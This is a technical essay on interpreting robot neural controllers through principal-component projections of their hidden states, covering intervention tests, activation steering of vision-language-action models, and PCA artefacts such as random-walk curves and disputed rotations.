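Labels on such plots still need to be checked against the robot's behaviour. Instructions with "and" formed their own group on the projection, but the grouping did not show how the network interpreted the word. A robot with red and blue flags raised both arms when told to raise "green and blue". The network had learned that "and" means both arms, whatever the colours, because that rule always worked in training.

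A tidy projection also does not guarantee that a network will handle new cases. Networks trained on half of the possible situations handled only about a third of the single-colour instructions left out of training, no better than chance, while those trained on three quarters handled more than 80%.

### Larger networks and camera images

A second task in the same study used recorded movements of a real robot, three bells and networks of up to 700 units. Performance improved as the networks grew to 500 units, then levelled off. On principal components 4 and 5, the states for "not green" lay close to those for "red and blue", which called for the same action. The states after "or" again formed an arch, though a less clean one.

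Later work replaced the simple colour codes with camera images. Nakajo, Murata and colleagues (2018), in *Acquisition of Viewpoint Transformation and Action Mappings*, trained a NAO robot to watch a person move a toy and then copy the movement. The person stood in one of five places and moved one of two toys sideways or upwards. One network compressed each image into ten numbers, and a recurrent network with 180 fast and 20 slow units combined these with the robot's joint angles. The robot trained on half of the 20 combinations and could reproduce the others.

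At the end of the demonstration, the fast units' states differed by the person's position, and the slow units' states differed by type of movement along their first principal component. Halfway through the robot's own movement, where the person had stood no longer mattered, and the fast units' states no longer reflected it. The slow units' paths returned to nearly the same point after each episode, as in the 2016 network.

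Nakajo and colleagues also projected the ten image numbers, a comparison with raw inputs that was missing for carbot. The images alone already separated the person's positions at the start of the demonstration and the two toys at the start of the robot's action, so the network may have taken both distinctions straight from its inputs. But the slow units distinguished the type of movement before the robot had begun to copy it, when the image numbers were grouped by toy instead.

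When the person stood in new places during tests, the robot still chose the right movement, even though the state sometimes landed in an unexpected part of the plot. So the robot's success did not always depend on the state's position on these components.

The trend towards larger networks has continued. OpenAI's cube-turning hand of 2019 had 1,024 LSTM units, and the 2026 arm had 512. Larger networks have not made the projections easier to read. In the arm, the first component explained about 20% of the variance, compared with 28.3% in the 30-unit layer of 2016, although the tasks differed and the data were processed differently.

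### What the paths add to the movement

Tangling is one way to compare the loops, rotations and branches, although only Rush and colleagues measured it. A plot of the instructed robot's joint angles would be highly tangled because the same posture comes before eight different movements, so eight paths leave a single point. The network gives each of these moments its own hidden state. The walking controller does something similar on a smaller scale, since its torques cross in a figure eight but its cell states don't cross. In the reaching arm, the rotation lies mostly outside the directions that predict the distance to the target, but it is less clear which similar-looking moments the rotation separates.

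The studies differ greatly in how much the hidden states reveal beyond what the robot's inputs and movements already show:

| Finding | Simpler explanation | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Loop during steady walking | Joint angles repeat with each stride | Very little |
| Loops ordered by walking speed | Desired speed is an input | Very little |
| Less tangling in cells than in torques | Partly the larger number of dimensions | Possibly, how the network separates similar torques |
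| Rotation during reaching | Partly the choice of plane | A pattern absent from the muscle currents, with a disputed role |
| Components that match the arms' posture | Joint angles are inputs | Very little |
| Branches before the robot moves | None in the current posture or words | Which behaviour comes next |
| Sides of the arch after "or" | None in the instruction, flags or posture | Which arm the robot will raise |

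The last two findings are the most informative because the robot stood still under nearly identical conditions and then did different things. Such moments are rare in walking and reaching, where the readings change constantly. An experimenter could create one in reaching, for example, by showing the controller a target, hiding it, and making the arm wait before it moves. If the hidden states during the wait predicted where the arm would go, neither the current readings nor the movement so far could explain the prediction.

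## Testing a reading by changing the hidden state

A hidden state can predict what a robot will do without helping to produce it. Suppose ten hidden units switch together whenever a robot changes its goal. Unit 1 stores the goal and drives the motors, while the other nine copy unit 1 and have no outgoing connections. The first principal component weights all ten equally, at about 0.32 each, explains all the variance and matches the robot's actions perfectly. But raising or lowering the nine copies together does not affect the robot's actions, even though this shift is almost parallel to the component (cosine similarity 0.95).

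Trained networks can similarly contain information that they don't act on. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examined vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot motion. Simple predictors trained on internal activations, called probes, could recover the link between the words and the scene (grounding) with over 99% accuracy. The study therefore locates the models' fault in the later pathway that produces actions.

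An intervention changes the hidden state during a run and leaves everything else alone. Meeden did this when she held one protoplan unit constant, and carbot stopped zigzagging. In the ten-unit example, pushing the hidden state along the first component would change the robot's actions, because the push also moves unit 1. A change in the actions therefore shows that something along the component affects them, but not that every unit with a large weight does.

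### Five kinds of intervention

Yamada and colleagues' robot could raise either arm after an instruction with "or", and the arm it raised depended on which side of an arch its hidden state lay. Each row of the table gives a way to test the conclusion that component $k$ selects the arm. The arrow means "replace with", and A and B are two runs in which the robot raised different arms.

| Intervention | Operation | Prediction | Control |
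|---|---|---|---|
| Push along the component | $h_t \leftarrow h_t + \varepsilon v_k$ | A push to the other side of the arch switches the arm | Pushes of equal size along random directions |
| Remove the component | $h_t \leftarrow h_t - v_k v_k^{\top}(h_t - \bar h)$ | Earlier episodes no longer affect the choice | Remove other directions with the same total variance |
| Hold a unit fixed | $h_{i,t} \leftarrow c$ | Holding a unit with a large weight in $v_k$ favours one arm | Hold an equally variable unit with a small weight in $v_k$ |
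| Reset the memory | $h_t \leftarrow \bar h$ | After the instruction, a reset removes the effect of earlier episodes | Reset before those episodes begin |
| Swap in another state | $h_t^{A} \leftarrow h_t^{B}$ | The robot raises the arm it raised in run B | Use a state from a run with the same choice as A |

A random push of equal size is not always a fair comparison. Take 256 units, each scaled to a variance of 1. A random direction has an average variance of 1, while a first component that explains 20% of the total has a variance of about 51. A push of 7 is then about one standard deviation along the component but seven along a typical random direction. The random push might disrupt the robot only because it is so unusual. The researcher can also match the pushes by variance, making each one the same number of standard deviations along its own direction $u$:

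$$\varepsilon_u = c\sqrt{u^{\top} C u}$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix and $c$ is the chosen number of standard deviations. This makes the random push much smaller, so it might fail only because it is weak. If the component has more effect than random directions under both kinds of matching, neither explanation is enough. One random direction is too few for either comparison, because it could happen to have an unusually large or small effect.

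A researcher usually has to remove a component at every time step, because the next update can rebuild it from the other units and the sensor readings. If the first component holds more than half the total variance, removing an equal amount from the other directions for comparison is impossible. The researcher can instead remove part of the component and match that smaller amount.

The effect of holding a unit fixed depends on the value chosen. Zero is ordinary for a unit that varies between −0.5 and 0.5 but extreme for one that normally stays near 0.9. Resetting the whole hidden state raises the same issue for every unit at once. In an LSTM, the reset must also cover the cell state, or the network can restore much of what the researcher erased.

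Swapping has the advantage that the new state is one the network has produced. Rush and colleagues mention an earlier study by Merel and colleagues, who silenced units in the controller of a simulated rodent or replaced its hidden states with states from other behavioural policies. A swap of the whole state tests everything in it at once. To test one component, the researcher can transfer only that score:

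$$h_t^{A} \leftarrow h_t^{A} + v_k v_k^{\top}\left(h_t^{B} - h_t^{A}\right)$$

The opposite test transfers everything except component $k$. If the robot still changes arms, the choice does not depend on that component alone.

### States that the network never visits

A large push can produce a state that never occurs in normal operation. The robot's response may then reveal how the network fails, not how it works. One warning sign is the distance of the new state from the mean, measured in standard deviations:

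$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{z_k^2}{\lambda_k}}$$

In the earlier example with three units, the eigenvalues were 0.95, 0.05 and 0.025. A push of size 1 from the mean along each component in turn moves the hidden state about 1.0, 4.5 and 6.3 standard deviations. The first push stays well within the range of the recorded states, while the third goes far outside it.

When the states form a loop, this distance can fail to flag a state that the network never reaches. The centre of the loop is the average state, so $D$ is zero there, even though the network's states all lie on the loop itself. Measuring the distance to the nearest recorded state would show the gap. Holding every unit at its average also puts the network at the centre of the loop, in a state it doesn't normally reach.

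A push can also produce the expected behaviour through a hidden state that the controller doesn't normally use. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines whether a successful push recreates an activation that the model naturally uses. Its test task has a visible coordinate and a hidden bit, with a known rule for how each move changes them. The researchers can change the hidden bit alone and check whether the model updates the edited state by the rule. The equivalent for a robot would be to push it from "seek" to "avoid" and check whether it then does everything that normally follows, including switching back at the right light level, since turning away once would be much weaker evidence.

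### Feedback can hide an effect

A robot's sensors may detect the result of a push and cause the controller to correct it. Consider a robot whose heading error $\theta_t$ follows

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.1\,a_t, \qquad a_t = -5\theta_t + d$$

where $a_t$ is the steering command and $d$ is the constant effect of a push that the experimenter applies at every step. With $d = 1$ and no initial error, the commands are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, while the heading settles only 0.2 away from its target. By the sixth step the command is 0.03. Someone who averaged the steering over a long run would see almost no effect, although the push is still acting at full strength.

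Replaying the same recorded sensor readings with and without the push avoids this. Here the command would differ by 1 at every step. The replay measures the effect on the network, so its result can differ from that of a live run, which measures what the robot does, without either being wrong. Another option is to look at the first step after a push, before the sensors have had time to respond.

Feedback can also make an effect grow. When Rush and colleagues held a walking robot's forward-speed reading at zero, the controller kept speeding the robot up until it fell. The reading stayed at zero throughout, but the robot's real speed moved further and further from it.

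### Fragile and robust walking controllers

In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) used interventions to study why some walking controllers recover from disturbances better than others. They trained the simulated ANYmal described earlier, whose controller has 128 LSTM cells, and tested it on flat ground. They counted the LSTM's cell states and outputs together as 256 recurrent values.

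Training traced the causes of an error back through sequences of four steps (80 milliseconds) for the LSTM4 controller and 16 steps (320 milliseconds) for LSTM16. The team also trained a feedforward controller. In one version of the training, random forces of up to 0.23 times body weight along each axis acted on the robot. At each step, a force had a 1% chance of starting or, if already active, a 2% chance of ending, so it lasted one second on average.

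The tests consisted of 20,400 trials with much harder sideways shoves, up to four times body weight and lasting 100 or 200 milliseconds. After training with random forces, LSTM16 reliably withstood shoves of up to 3.5 times body weight in one direction and 3 times in the other, while LSTM4 withstood up to 2.5 and 1.5 times. LSTM4 did worse than the feedforward controller, and the feedforward controller was also best among those trained without random forces, so memory alone does not make a controller robust.

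The team then searched for fixed points. LSTM16 had two stable points and, between them, a saddle whose single unstable direction pointed towards both. LSTM4 had two stable points, four saddles and one point on the border of stability. When the team set all sensory input to zero and commanded the robots to stand, LSTM4 stepped in place while LSTM16 stood still.

Rush and colleagues link the stepping to LSTM4's more complicated set of fixed points, but they compare only one network of each kind. Training several networks with each sequence length might show that the number of saddles has little to do with balance. Rush and colleagues also note that the LSTM still receives some input when the sensors read zero, because the earlier layers have constant biases. They would expect both robots to stand still without those biases. The stepping may therefore depend on this input as much as on the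 number of fixed points.

### Pushing the walking rhythm

For the main intervention, LSTM16 walked forward at 2 metres per second while the team pushed its recurrent state along principal components. The team repeated the account in a journal article the next year, which makes clear that there were three trials:

| Push | Result |
|---|---|
| Component 1, along the path's direction of motion | Lasting shift in the timing of the stride, visible in components 1 to 4 |
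| Component 1, at right angles to the motion | Component 1 returns to its usual path; components 2 to 4 barely change |
| Component 4, along the direction of motion | Almost no effect |

The state returned to its usual loop within half a stride, or about 0.2 seconds, and the robot kept walking in all three trials. The team concluded that the recurrent activity has low-dimensional structure, like the activity an earlier study found in primates trained to reach.

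The first two trials applied the same push at different moments and produced different effects, so the push's size and direction cannot explain the difference. But any stable cycle behaves this way. A push along the loop permanently shifts the state's timing, while a push away from the loop fades. These two trials support a stable cycle, but provide little evidence about how many dimensions it needs.

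The lasting shift is more informative, because it suggests that the recurrent state helps set the robot's rhythm. If the sensor readings alone set the timing, they should have pulled the network back into step with the legs. But the push may instead have shifted the rhythm through the sensors, by briefly changing the motor torques and moving the legs. Applying the same brief torque change without altering the recurrent state would test this.

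The only evidence for low-dimensional structure would be the difference between components 1 and 4. But one push along component 4 can't represent the other 252 directions, and the team reports neither a random-direction control nor repeated pushes of different sizes. Many random pushes, matched first by size and then by variance, would show whether most directions have little effect.

The 2023 abstract also reports that fragile controllers kept walking when the team set their recurrent states to zero. The team interprets this to mean that these controllers rely more on their sensors and less on memory. The paper gives no numbers for this test, and the journal version complicates the interpretation.

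### The journal version

In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) drop the comparison of fixed points and study four new controllers, all trained on sequences of 16 steps. One was trained on flat ground, one on mixed terrain, one on flat ground with random forces, and one on mixed terrain with random forces. They then pushed the robots sideways for 80 milliseconds with a force of 3.5 times body weight. Averaged over the stride, the controller trained with both mixed terrain and random forces recovered in 54.1% of trials. The controller trained on mixed terrain without random forces recovered in 3.6%, and the other two never recovered.

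Recovery depended heavily on timing. At the start of a stride, the best controller recovered almost every time. It threw its right hind leg out to the side, with the hip reaching about 150 degrees, which widened its stance. The team used this moment to find out which parts of the network the recovery depended on.

The researchers held chosen units at their average values from normal walking. With all the recurrent units held, the robot still walked but slowed to 1.6 metres per second. Sensor readings could still pass through the LSTM to the motors. This result weakens the earlier argument about fragile controllers, because they are no longer the only ones that can walk without working memory. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because the earlier test used different controllers and zeros instead of averages.

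Recovery from a shove was far more sensitive:

| What the team held fixed | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Pitch-rate reading | 99% |
| Roll-rate reading | 12% |
| Sideways-velocity reading | 0% |
| Four LSTM outputs | 42% |
| Seven memory cells | 3% |

The team chose the four outputs by calculating how strongly each one contributed to the torque at the right hind hip. They multiplied each output's activity by the effect that a small change in it had on the torque. These outputs feed the motor layer directly, so holding them fixed interferes with the immediate motor command as well as with any use of memory.

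The team found the seven memory cells through a broader search. In each of 400 trials, they fixed eight random cells, then added eight more at a time until all 128 were fixed. They then looked for cells that were often fixed when the robot fell. Fixing these seven reduced the recovery rate to 3%, while random sets came close to that only when they included nearly every cell.

The component pushes had no random control of this kind. The control matches the number of cells but not their variance, so part of the difference could arise because the seven cells change more during a recovery than the random ones. The test also doesn't show what the seven cells store. The hip calculation had picked out only two of them, so the other five probably help in some way other than driving that joint.

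These experiments don't establish that the plotted loop produces the recovery. The strongest result concerns individual cells, and the team pushed the hidden state along components only while the robot was walking undisturbed, when it hardly needed its memory. Removing each component in turn during a shove would connect the two experiments. If the robot still recovered without component 1 but fell without a component with much less variance, the most prominent part of the plot would be a poor guide to how the robot recovers.

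### Steering models with words

Interventions have become common in research on vision-language-action models, where they are called activation steering. These models are built from transformers, networks that pass a list of activations through many layers, each of which adds to it. OpenVLA, one such model, chooses each action from the current observation and does not carry a hidden state between steps. A push to its activations therefore tests a direction's effect on only one action unless the experimenter repeats it, whereas a recurrent network can carry a push forward into later steps.

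Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did not use principal components. They started with the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is

$$F(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\,w_i$$

where the vector $w_i$ is fixed after training and the coefficient $m_i(x)$ depends on the input $x$. Multiplying $w_i$ by the model's output table shows which words or actions it makes more likely. The team gathered vectors that favoured words such as "up", "slow" or "fast" into a set $S$ and replaced their coefficients with a constant $\alpha$. This shifts the layer's output by

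$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in S} (\alpha - m_i(x))\,w_i$$

In simulated household tasks, OpenVLA's arm moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones. This compares two interventions, so it does not show how much either one changed normal behaviour. Steering with "up" vectors from the later layers had almost as much effect as steering with vectors from all the layers, while vectors from the early layers had little effect.

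The team also used a real UR5 robot arm with π0-FAST, a three-billion-parameter model. They first trained it on demonstrations with low, medium and high movements, or slow, medium and fast ones, without labelling these differences in the instructions. Each intervention set six vectors to a coefficient of 10. The "low" intervention lowered the arm's highest point, and the "slow" intervention made the planned movements smaller. The "high" and "fast" interventions produced results close to normal.

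Six randomly chosen vectors with the same coefficient also had little effect, which supports the choice of "low" and "slow" vectors. But the team used one fixed random set for the whole evaluation, and using the same coefficient doesn't guarantee that each set changes the hidden state equally, because the vectors' lengths and original coefficients can differ.

In the height test, the robot carried out the steered actions. In the speed test, it carried out only the unsteered actions, while the team recorded what each steered version would have done next. Every version therefore received the same camera images, which removed the effect of feedback. Because the robot never carried out the steered actions, the speed test did not establish whether "slow" steering would make a real arm complete its task more slowly.

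### A fixed push and an adjustable one

Strong steering can damage the rest of a robot's behaviour. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) selected ten vectors by a similar word-based method and tried to raise OpenVLA's arm or speed it up. They compared fixed coefficients with two methods of adjusting the coefficient. One calculated it from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The other used a second network, trained separately for each task with a reward for both steering and task success.

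| Steering | Task success when raising the arm | Task success when speeding it up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.37% | 71.37% |
| Fixed coefficient of 20 | 27.37% | 1.8% |
| Adjusted from the error | 71% | 72.5% |
| Adjusted by a trained network | 73.88% | 76.12% |

The fixed push did not reliably have its intended effect. The arm's average height fell in all four groups of tasks, and its average speed fell in two. The push had mostly stopped the robot from working, but a researcher who looked only for a change in behaviour could have counted this as a success.

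The adjustable versions kept the success rate high but changed the movement very little. With the trained network, average speed in the four groups stayed within about 2% of normal. In a second set of simulated pick-and-place tasks, speed rose more, from 16.93 to 21.38 centimetres per second, and success rose from 40% to 48.9%. Since training rewarded success as well as speed, the higher success rate isn't good evidence that the ten vectors represent speed.

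### Steering with covariance

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, used a method much closer to principal component analysis. They recorded activations from the part of the model that produces actions and calculated their covariance matrix $C$. From this they built a conceptor, a filter that keeps directions of high variance and shrinks the others:

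$$K = C\left(C + \alpha^{-2} I\right)^{-1}$$

The filter has the same eigenvectors as $C$ and multiplies the score on component $k$ by $\lambda_k / (\lambda_k + \alpha^{-2})$, where $\alpha$ sets how much the filter keeps. With $\alpha^{-2} = 0.05$, the three components in the earlier example would keep 95%, 50% and 33% of their scores.

The team built one filter from successful runs, $K_+$, and another from failures, $K_-$. They combined them to favour directions that were prominent in success but not in failure:

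$$K_{\text{steer}} = \left(K_+^{-1} + (I - K_-)^{-1} - I\right)^{-1}$$

During a run, they replaced the activations $h$ with

$$h' = (1-\beta)h + \beta K_{\text{steer}}h$$

The strength $\beta$ was usually 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.1, the operation leaves a fully favoured direction unchanged and shrinks a fully rejected one by 10%, so it is a mild form of component removal.

Miao and colleagues fitted the filters to 15 runs per task and tested them on 30 others. On ten long simulated tasks, the success rate of the model π0.5 rose from 43% to 80%. They used an early version of the model because the fully trained one rarely failed. In randomized kitchen scenes, they used fully trained versions of GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy, whose success rates rose from 59% to 75% and from 32% to 46%, respectively.

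For a control, they kept the filter's eigenvalues but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones. They also tried a push along the single direction from the average failure to the average success. The table shows the change in success rate:

| Intervention | GR00T N1.5, kitchen tasks | π0.5, tabletop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Filter from success and failure | +16 points | +22 points |
| Single average direction | +3 points | +10 points |
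| Random directions with the same eigenvalues | −2 points | −3 points |

The random control applies the same filtering strengths to random directions, so mildly shrinking arbitrary directions does not explain the gain. But the control does not match the amount of recorded activity that the filter removes, because random eigenvectors need not line up with the directions in which the activations vary. The size of the gains is also a little uncertain. According to the text, the team chose its settings on the fitting runs, but the tabletop results are described as the best of nine settings for each task. Choosing that setting on the test runs would exaggerate the benefit.

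The team then tried π0.5 on the DROID robot-arm platform, where it had to open a drawer, close a microwave and put a toy duck in a cabinet. Over 15 trials per task, steering raised the average success rate by about 40 percentage points. This increase doesn't identify a strategy such as "approach from above", because the favoured directions could affect the grip, the timing or several things at once.

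When the team applied filters from one task to another, the gain correlated with overlap between the tasks' failure directions (0.30 in one set of tasks and 0.49 in the other), not with overlap between their success directions. The PCA plot might suggest instead that filters transfer because tasks share a way of succeeding, since successful runs from different tasks lay close together while failures spread into separate regions. The correlations are modest, but they come from testing the filters on simulated robots, and the plot alone could not show whether a filter transfers.

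### Navigation and swapped activations

Steering can also change whether a model reasons before choosing an action. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) calculated an average vector from simulated runs and used it to prompt reasoning in a navigation model. Across four settings, the model reasoned 20% to 100% of the time with this vector and no more than 3% of the time with a random one, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would have prompted the reasoning.

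The researchers then ran more than 40 trials with a real robot in eight scenes. An operator waited until the robot had made a wrong choice or become stuck in a loop, then applied the vector. The robot recovered from 59.3% of these failures. A random change to the hidden state might also free a robot stuck in a loop, so the real trials need the same control before the recoveries can count as evidence for this particular direction.

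Another way to change the hidden state is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses it to find where the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 process changes in wording. If the instruction contains "left" and the patch comes from a run with "right", a useful patch should make the arm reach for the right-hand object and still complete the grasp. A patch that only makes the arm miss the left-hand object would show that the activations affect the arm's movement, but not that they carry the instruction.

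## How a projection can mislead

Testing an interpretation by changing hidden states requires a working controller and many runs, while a plot takes minutes, so researchers often interpret the plot alone. Some of the patterns that look most like a strategy can appear for unrelated reasons. For example, random steps can produce a smooth curve, and the swing of a robot's legs can produce a loop. Quick checks catch many of these errors before any intervention is needed.

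### Smooth curves from random steps

Suppose a hidden state ignores the sensors and moves at random:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

Here $\xi_t$ is a list of random numbers with an average of zero. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that a long random walk of this kind gives a smooth, regular curve on any pair of principal components, even though its steps are random, if the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. They were studying plots of a network's weights during training, but the proof doesn't depend on where the numbers come from.

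The reason is easier to see if we compute the components in another way. PCA gives the same scores if we start from a table with one row and one column per time step, in which the entry for steps $s$ and $t$ is the product $\tilde h_s^{\top} \tilde h_t$ of the two centred states. The eigenvectors of this table are the scores over time, apart from their scale. In a random walk, the states at steps $s$ and $t$ share every random step up to the earlier of the two, so before centring the entry is proportional to the smaller of $s$ and $t$. The inverse of that table is much simpler. Away from the edges, each row has a 2 on the diagonal, a −1 on either side and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector $u$ of the inverse, with eigenvalue $\mu$, therefore satisfies

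$$-u_{t-1} + 2u_t - u_{t+1} = \mu u_t$$

A cosine fits this equation, because $\cos\omega(t-1) + \cos\omega(t+1) = 2\cos\omega\cos\omega t$. That gives $\mu = 2(1-\cos\omega)$, which is close to $\omega^2$ for slow waves. The ends of the recording allow only $\omega = \pi k/T$, so component $k$ completes $k$ half-cycles during the run. Its variance is proportional to $1/\mu$ and hence to $1/k^2$. Since the sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, its share of the variance is $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$:

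| Component | Share of variance | Score during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | Half a cycle, from one extreme to the other |
| 2 | 15.2% | One cycle |
| 3 | 6.8% | One and a half cycles |
| 4 | 3.8% | Two cycles |

A plot of the first two components would show 76% of the variance of a process that has no strategy, and the path would form an arch. On components 2 and 3, the path crosses itself where the states one-sixth and five-sixths of the way through the run land on the same point. Someone who saw only that second plot might conclude that the network had returned to an earlier state, although the two states lie near opposite ends of component 1.

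Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the curves with a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. A robot recording usually has more steps than units, so their proof doesn't strictly apply. But each entry in the table sums contributions from all the units, so if many units vary independently, the random errors largely average out and the slowest curves should still appear.

Economists call a similar effect "spurious factors." *Spurious Factors in Data with Local to Unit Roots* describes how a few components can seem to explain most of the variation in a large set of unrelated series. Plotted over time, these components resemble cosine waves. The paper conjectures that the same happens when researchers sample continuous processes at high frequency, as they usually do when recording a robot.

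Hidden units can't wander without limit, because most networks gradually forget. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein therefore also studied a walk with a pull towards the centre:

$$h_t = (1-\alpha)h_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

With an eigenvalue of 0.99 ($\alpha = 0.01$), a disturbance lasts about 100 steps. A 100-step recording of such a network would look much like a pure random walk, but over 5,000 steps the first few components would have nearly equal variances. Short recordings of networks with long memories are therefore the most likely to mislead.

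A slow, dominant first component is also common in brains. In recordings from several brain areas, *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* (2026) found that components with more variance changed more slowly, as its model predicted. So a component's slowness is not evidence that it tracks a goal.

Meeden and colleagues found four regions when they plotted carbot's hidden states on principal components 2 and 3. The random-walk artefact can't explain these regions, because the leading components of a random walk change slowly, while carbot's path jumped between regions from one step to the next.

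### Testing a smooth curve

The most direct way to check a component is to measure how much variance it explains in a second run. If 128 units follow independent random walks with steps of equal size, the first component of one run explains about 61% of that run's variance but, on average, only 1/128 (0.8%) of the variance in another run. A direction that the controller uses regularly should explain a similar share in both.

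Analysing half of a recording also helps to distinguish a random walk from the rhythm of a robot's walking. The curves of a random walk stretch to fit the recording, so component 2 completes one cycle over 1,000 time steps and also one cycle over the first 500 when the researcher analyses only those. A walking rhythm has the same period in both analyses.

Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, advise researchers always to compare PCA on the original values with PCA on the step-to-step changes. In a random walk, the changes are independent, so the smooth curves disappear. Franses and Janssens suggest a similar comparison with PCA run after removing each series' dependence on its own past. Components that look similar before and after are less likely to be spurious.

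For a robot controller, these comparisons can also remove the signal the researcher is looking for. For example, a goal unit might switch between −1 and +1 every 50 steps while another unit alternates between −0.2 and +0.2 at every step. The goal unit has 25 times as much variance, but because it changes only once every 50 steps, its mean squared change is 0.08, compared with 0.16 for the alternating unit. PCA on the changes would therefore rank the goal unit second. Since a component that weakens after differencing may be a real memory, the test on a second run is the better guide.

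Climate researchers have faced the same difficulty with singular spectrum analysis (SSA), a relative of PCA for time series. Some took pairs of wave-like components a quarter of a cycle apart as signs of a physical oscillation. *Monte Carlo SSA* instead tests for oscillations against coloured noise, which is random but can swing slowly. A robot researcher could similarly generate artificial units that are as smooth as the real ones but independent of each other, and count how often PCA finds a wave as strong as the one in the real data.

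### One event at several times

Differences in timing between units can also add components. Suppose that a foot touches the ground and every hidden unit responds with the same pulse $z(t)$, but unit $i$ responds earlier by a small time $\tau_i$. Kobak and colleagues show what follows from a short expansion:

$$h_i(t) = a_i\, z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t)$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of the unit's response and $z'$ is the slope of the pulse. If all the $\tau_i$ were zero, the hidden state would move back and forth along one line. With different timings, it also moves along a second direction, in proportion to the slope. If the pulse is bell-shaped and the standard deviation of the timings is half the pulse's standard deviation in time, the second direction accounts for about 11% of the variance.

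One principal component can follow a pulse in the network's activity while another follows the slope of that pulse. The slope is positive while the pulse rises and negative while it falls, so on a plot of the two components the path leaves the resting state, circles round and comes back. This looks like a rotation with two variables, although the network has responded to only one event.

Larger timing differences add further components with more swings. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that PCA produces wave-like components from signals that are smooth or shifted in time, even if nothing in the system oscillates. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses this result and compares the effect to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow waves and discards fast ones. Many different signals share similar slow waves,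 so quite different recordings can yield similar components.

Kobak and colleagues were concerned with neurons recorded in separate sessions, where the animal's timing varies. A researcher records all of a controller's units at once, so any timing differences between them are real and may even be useful to the network. But it would be a mistake to count these differences as additional variables that the network tracks. To check for this, a researcher can shift each unit's activity to the best common alignment and repeat the PCA. If one component then explains nearly all the variance, the other components in the original PCA reflected timing.

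Differences in timing between runs cause this problem if the researcher treats each run's whole time course as one data point. *Quasicyclic Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives an example built from six shifted copies of a single pulse. The six leading principal components reveal little about the pulse, whereas a method that looks for shifted copies recovers it closely. If each data point is instead the state at one moment, timing differences don't cause the problem as long as the units shift together, because the state still moves along the same line.

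### The dispute over rotations

Chen and colleagues looked for rotation in their robot arm with jPCA, a method from Churchland and colleagues' 2012 study of monkeys. Churchland's group reported that activity in motor cortex rotates in the same direction during many different reaches. They took this as evidence that motor cortex works as a dynamical system, in which present activity produces the activity that follows, rather than as a set of neurons that each represent some feature of the movement.

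In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* (2019), Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues argue that a rotation shows much less. If one neuron's activity follows a sine wave and another's follows a cosine, plotting one against the other gives a circle, regardless of why they peak in that order. They reanalysed the 2012 recordings, which covered 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach, and sorted the neurons by when their average activity peaked. The order stayed roughly the same from one reach to another.

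They then averaged the early, middle and late neurons separately and plotted the three averages against each other. The paths curved much like the published rotations. The paths still curved after the team shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron, which removes any relation between neurons that is specific to a particular reach.

A simulation without any movement showed the same thing. Each of 218 artificial neurons produced one bump of activity of random height, slightly later than the neuron before it. jPCA found circles as long as the whole sequence started earlier in some conditions than in others. This variation was necessary because jPCA subtracts the average over all conditions by default, which removes most of a sequence that is the same in every condition. When all the neurons peaked together, jPCA found no circles.

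Dyer and Kording cite this work as showing that jPCA finds rotational dynamics even where none exist. Their claim goes slightly further than the simulations, which produced circles only when there was a consistent sequence. A circle therefore indicates that the activity follows a consistent sequence, but not what causes it. One neuron might drive the next, or all of them might respond to the same input with different delays. Lebedev and colleagues add that jPCA would find rotations even in combined recordings from different monkeys, whose neurons cannot drive each other.

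Ordinary regression also turned the monkey recordings into a circle or a figure eight. The fitted weights even worked on reaches left out of the fitting, because the neurons respond similarly in all reaches. Success on held-out conditions is therefore weak evidence if those conditions closely resemble the ones used for fitting.

*Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) used a somewhat similar simulation, with neurons tuned to the direction of movement, but its results supported the dynamical interpretation. Lebedev and colleagues object that some of its shuffled data may have been unsuitable for jPCA, because subtracting the average can leave too little for the method to fit.

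Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016), in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure*, tested whether motor cortex activity follows its own dynamics or reflects external variables, without looking for rotations. They compared how simply the data could be described across neurons and across conditions. If activity follows a linear rule $h_{t+1} = Mh_t$, the starting state determines all later states. When the starting states of all the reaches are mixtures of three states, the complete time courses are therefore mixtures of three time courses, and the data are simple across conditions. If neurons instead mix a few external variables, such as hand speed, a few typical neurons are enough to reconstruct the rest, and the data are simple across neurons. Among the existing models they examined, only dynamical ones matched the motor cortex.

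This is better evidence for dynamics than a circular plot, but the reasoning applies to idealized linear models. A robot controller receives new sensor readings throughout the movement, so its data may fit neither case well.

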